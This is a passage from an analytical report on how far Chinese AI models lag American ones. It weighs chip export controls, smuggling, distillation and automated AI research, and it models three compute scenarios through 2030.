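Instead the gap narrowed until July, when Kimi K3 came out about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DW reported that K3 matched or beat Claude on some tests with far less computing power. In mid-September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the gap. In November, the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index grew sharply. The prediction was wrong for most of the year but may have started to come true at the end.

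One likely reason is that Chinese developers got Blackwells anyway, by renting them abroad or buying them from smugglers. Distillation also gave them some of the benefit of the Blackwells that American laboratories used. New chips also take months to affect released models, because a laboratory has to build the cluster, then train and test the model. If that delay explains most of the error, the forecasters were right about the direction but too early.

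Forecasts of chip production have been more accurate. McGuire's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's, made under assumptions favorable to Huawei, was close to Epoch AI's later estimate. He and others had more trouble predicting how Chinese developers would get around the chip shortage.

When Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, analysts at the bank Jefferies forecast that the gap "would at least stay, if not expand", according to Quartz. The forecast was too vague to test properly, but the lag up to late 2025 fits it and the narrowing in the first half of 2026 does not.

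### Automated research and a growing lead

A steady ratio of chips normally produces a steady lag. Automated research could change that, and the argument has four steps:

1. A laboratory with more chips can run more AI agents and more experiments.
2. With more of both, it finds better training methods sooner.
3. Better methods raise its effective compute, which gives it a better model.
4. The better model does a larger share of the next round of research.

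Anthropic argues in its paper that a rival with fewer chips goes through the same development cycle more slowly, so the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the rival's, R, grows every year even if the ratio of chips does not. It expects the cycle to speed up as models do more of the research.

OpenAI's figures show that the first step is well under way. In October 2026, its agents, working without human help, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026), and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

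Few Chinese laboratories would have enough chips to work this way. At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day. The agents need fewer chips than that because list prices include OpenAI's profit, but the 750 H100s that a Chinese customer can rent without a licence would still support only a few dozen such researchers.

The evidence for the later steps is weaker. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. If American developers kept up that pace and Chinese developers stayed at the old one, China's lag would grow by about 10 months every year. But METR's figures don't show that agents caused the faster fall, and it may be a one-off.

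#### Where the loop could stall

People still do much of the work, and they limit how fast it can go. Suppose that all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks and that the 46% the agents can finish took no time at all. People would still have to do the other 54%:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.9

If agents could finish 90% of the tasks, the work could go at most 10 times faster. Most of the speedup therefore comes late, when people have few tasks left. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

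The agents are also better at some tasks than others. OpenAI estimates that they succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in September, warns that research has "many potential bottlenecks", so overall progress would probably be slower than the company's measures of agent use suggest. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

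Experiments are another bottleneck in automated AI research. An agent can propose a hundred large training runs in an afternoon, but the laboratory needs chips to carry them out. This slows every laboratory, especially those with fewer chips, so it would slow American progress without necessarily helping China catch up.

#### What a follower still gains

Faster research can shorten or lengthen China's lag, depending on how well American laboratories keep their methods secret. Suppose automation raises the yearly gain from better methods from tenfold to 100-fold, while training compute grows fivefold a year. If Chinese developers get every new method at once, a tenfold shortage of chips puts them about 4 months behind instead of 7. If their methods keep improving only tenfold a year while American methods improve 100-fold, the lag grows by more than 4 months every year.

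Chinese laboratories can also automate their own research, though later than American ones. In October, a laboratory seven months behind OpenAI would have had agents about as good as OpenAI's were in March, when they finished 23% of the shorter tasks. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories also use American models as research tools.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities China gets from its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the help of American models. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down for safety reasons. If China depends heavily on American progress, its developers would slow down as well, and an American pause of six months would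 shorten the lag by less than six months. Forecasts that extrapolate the present lag can't answer this, because the lag doesn't show where the follower's progress comes from.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The scenarios below start from the estimates of chip stocks at the end of 2026. American companies have the equivalent of 33.5 million H100s and Chinese developers have 4.5 million, including 0.9 million rented abroad, so R is 7.4. The formula gives a lag of 6 to 9 months, close to the 4 to 8 months found in tests.

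American companies added 17 million in 2026. In every scenario, their additions double each year, which is somewhat slower than the recent growth in chip sales, to allow for limits on power and money. China made the equivalent of 1.1 million in 2026, and its output then grows 60% a year, about as fast as Huawei's did in 2026. This growth rate is generous to China, because both McGuire and Epoch AI expect Huawei to fall behind Nvidia faster than it implies. The scenarios also assume that no chips wear out.

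| | Controls hold and rental closes | Controls leak or Washington trades them away | China makes chips in volume with its own advanced lithography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips gained each year | none | a tenth of American additions | none |
| Chips now rented abroad | lost | kept | lost |
| Growth in Chinese output | 60% a year | 60% a year | 60% a year to 2028, then threefold a year |
| Chinese stock at end of 2030 (millions of H100s) | 20 | 72 | 42 |
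| American stock (millions of H100s) | 544 | 544 | 544 |
| R | 27 | 7.6 | 13 |
| Lag if effective compute grows 50-fold a year | 10 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Lag if it grows 20-fold | 13 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| Lag if it grows 6-fold | 22 months | 14 months | 17 months |

The 50-fold rate assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, which probably can't last until 2030. The other two rates assume that compute doubles each year and that better methods bring a tenfold gain in one case and a threefold gain in the other.

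Smuggling and licensed sales on the scale of 2026 would not keep R steady, since they came to only about 3% of American additions that year. If that share continued and China kept its rented chips, R would rise to about 14, and the lag at the 20-fold rate would be 11 months. To hold its position, China would need about three times that share, which would probably require a change in American policy or much more rental.

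By 2030, the lithography scenario shortens the lag by only three months at the 20-fold rate, because new factories would have had just two years to add to the stock. The effect is this small even though the scenario assumes enough Chinese memory and volume production from 2029, which is earlier than Epoch AI thinks likely. Most of the benefit would come after 2030, and one more year on the same path would lower R to about 9.

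The lag depends more on methods than on any of the chip inputs. If American laboratories developed methods ten times as efficient as China's and kept them secret, the lag would grow by another nine months in every scenario at the 20-fold rate. With the controls holding, it would reach 22 months, which is within Anthropic's range. A slower yearly gain from methods also lengthens the lag to 22 months, but it doesn't leave Chinese developers worse off relative to American ones, because R stays at 27 and both take longer to make the same progress.

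### How far to trust the forecasts

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, and the longer lead it forecasts depends on Washington adopting the policies it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its opinions and of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic's paper calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's near-parity to talent, loopholes and distillation. This reasoning is hard to test, because a wide gap would confirm that the controls work and a narrow one would confirm that they need tightening.

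Other forecasters also have policy positions or commercial interests. McGuire opposed the H200 sales, and OpenAI sells the kind of agents whose progress it reports. DeepSeek's researchers made their estimate for internal use, which makes it less likely to be propaganda, but The News International doesn't say who disclosed it or why.

The rules have changed too quickly for forecasts to be tested. In January 2026, according to MEXC, Chinese companies were discussing how to rent Nvidia's new Rubin chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, which was mostly legal. In May, Anthropic's paper still listed foreign data centres as an open route, but by November large contracts to use them needed a licence. Forecasts to 2030 also depend on assumptions about the US president elected in 2028.

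Specialists outside the companies are no more certain. Lambert (2026) introduced *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a conversation with Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain about automated research and the US-China gap, by writing that both of them had "so much uncertainty with exactly where we are heading".

The scenarios are therefore better for comparing inputs than for predicting the lag in 2030. The forecasts for the next few months are easier to check. If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 and Moonshot releases Kimi K4 around January, the November warnings of delay will have been too pessimistic. If K4 has not appeared by mid-2027, Moonshot's own forecast will have been about right, although ordinary engineering trouble could also delay a model.
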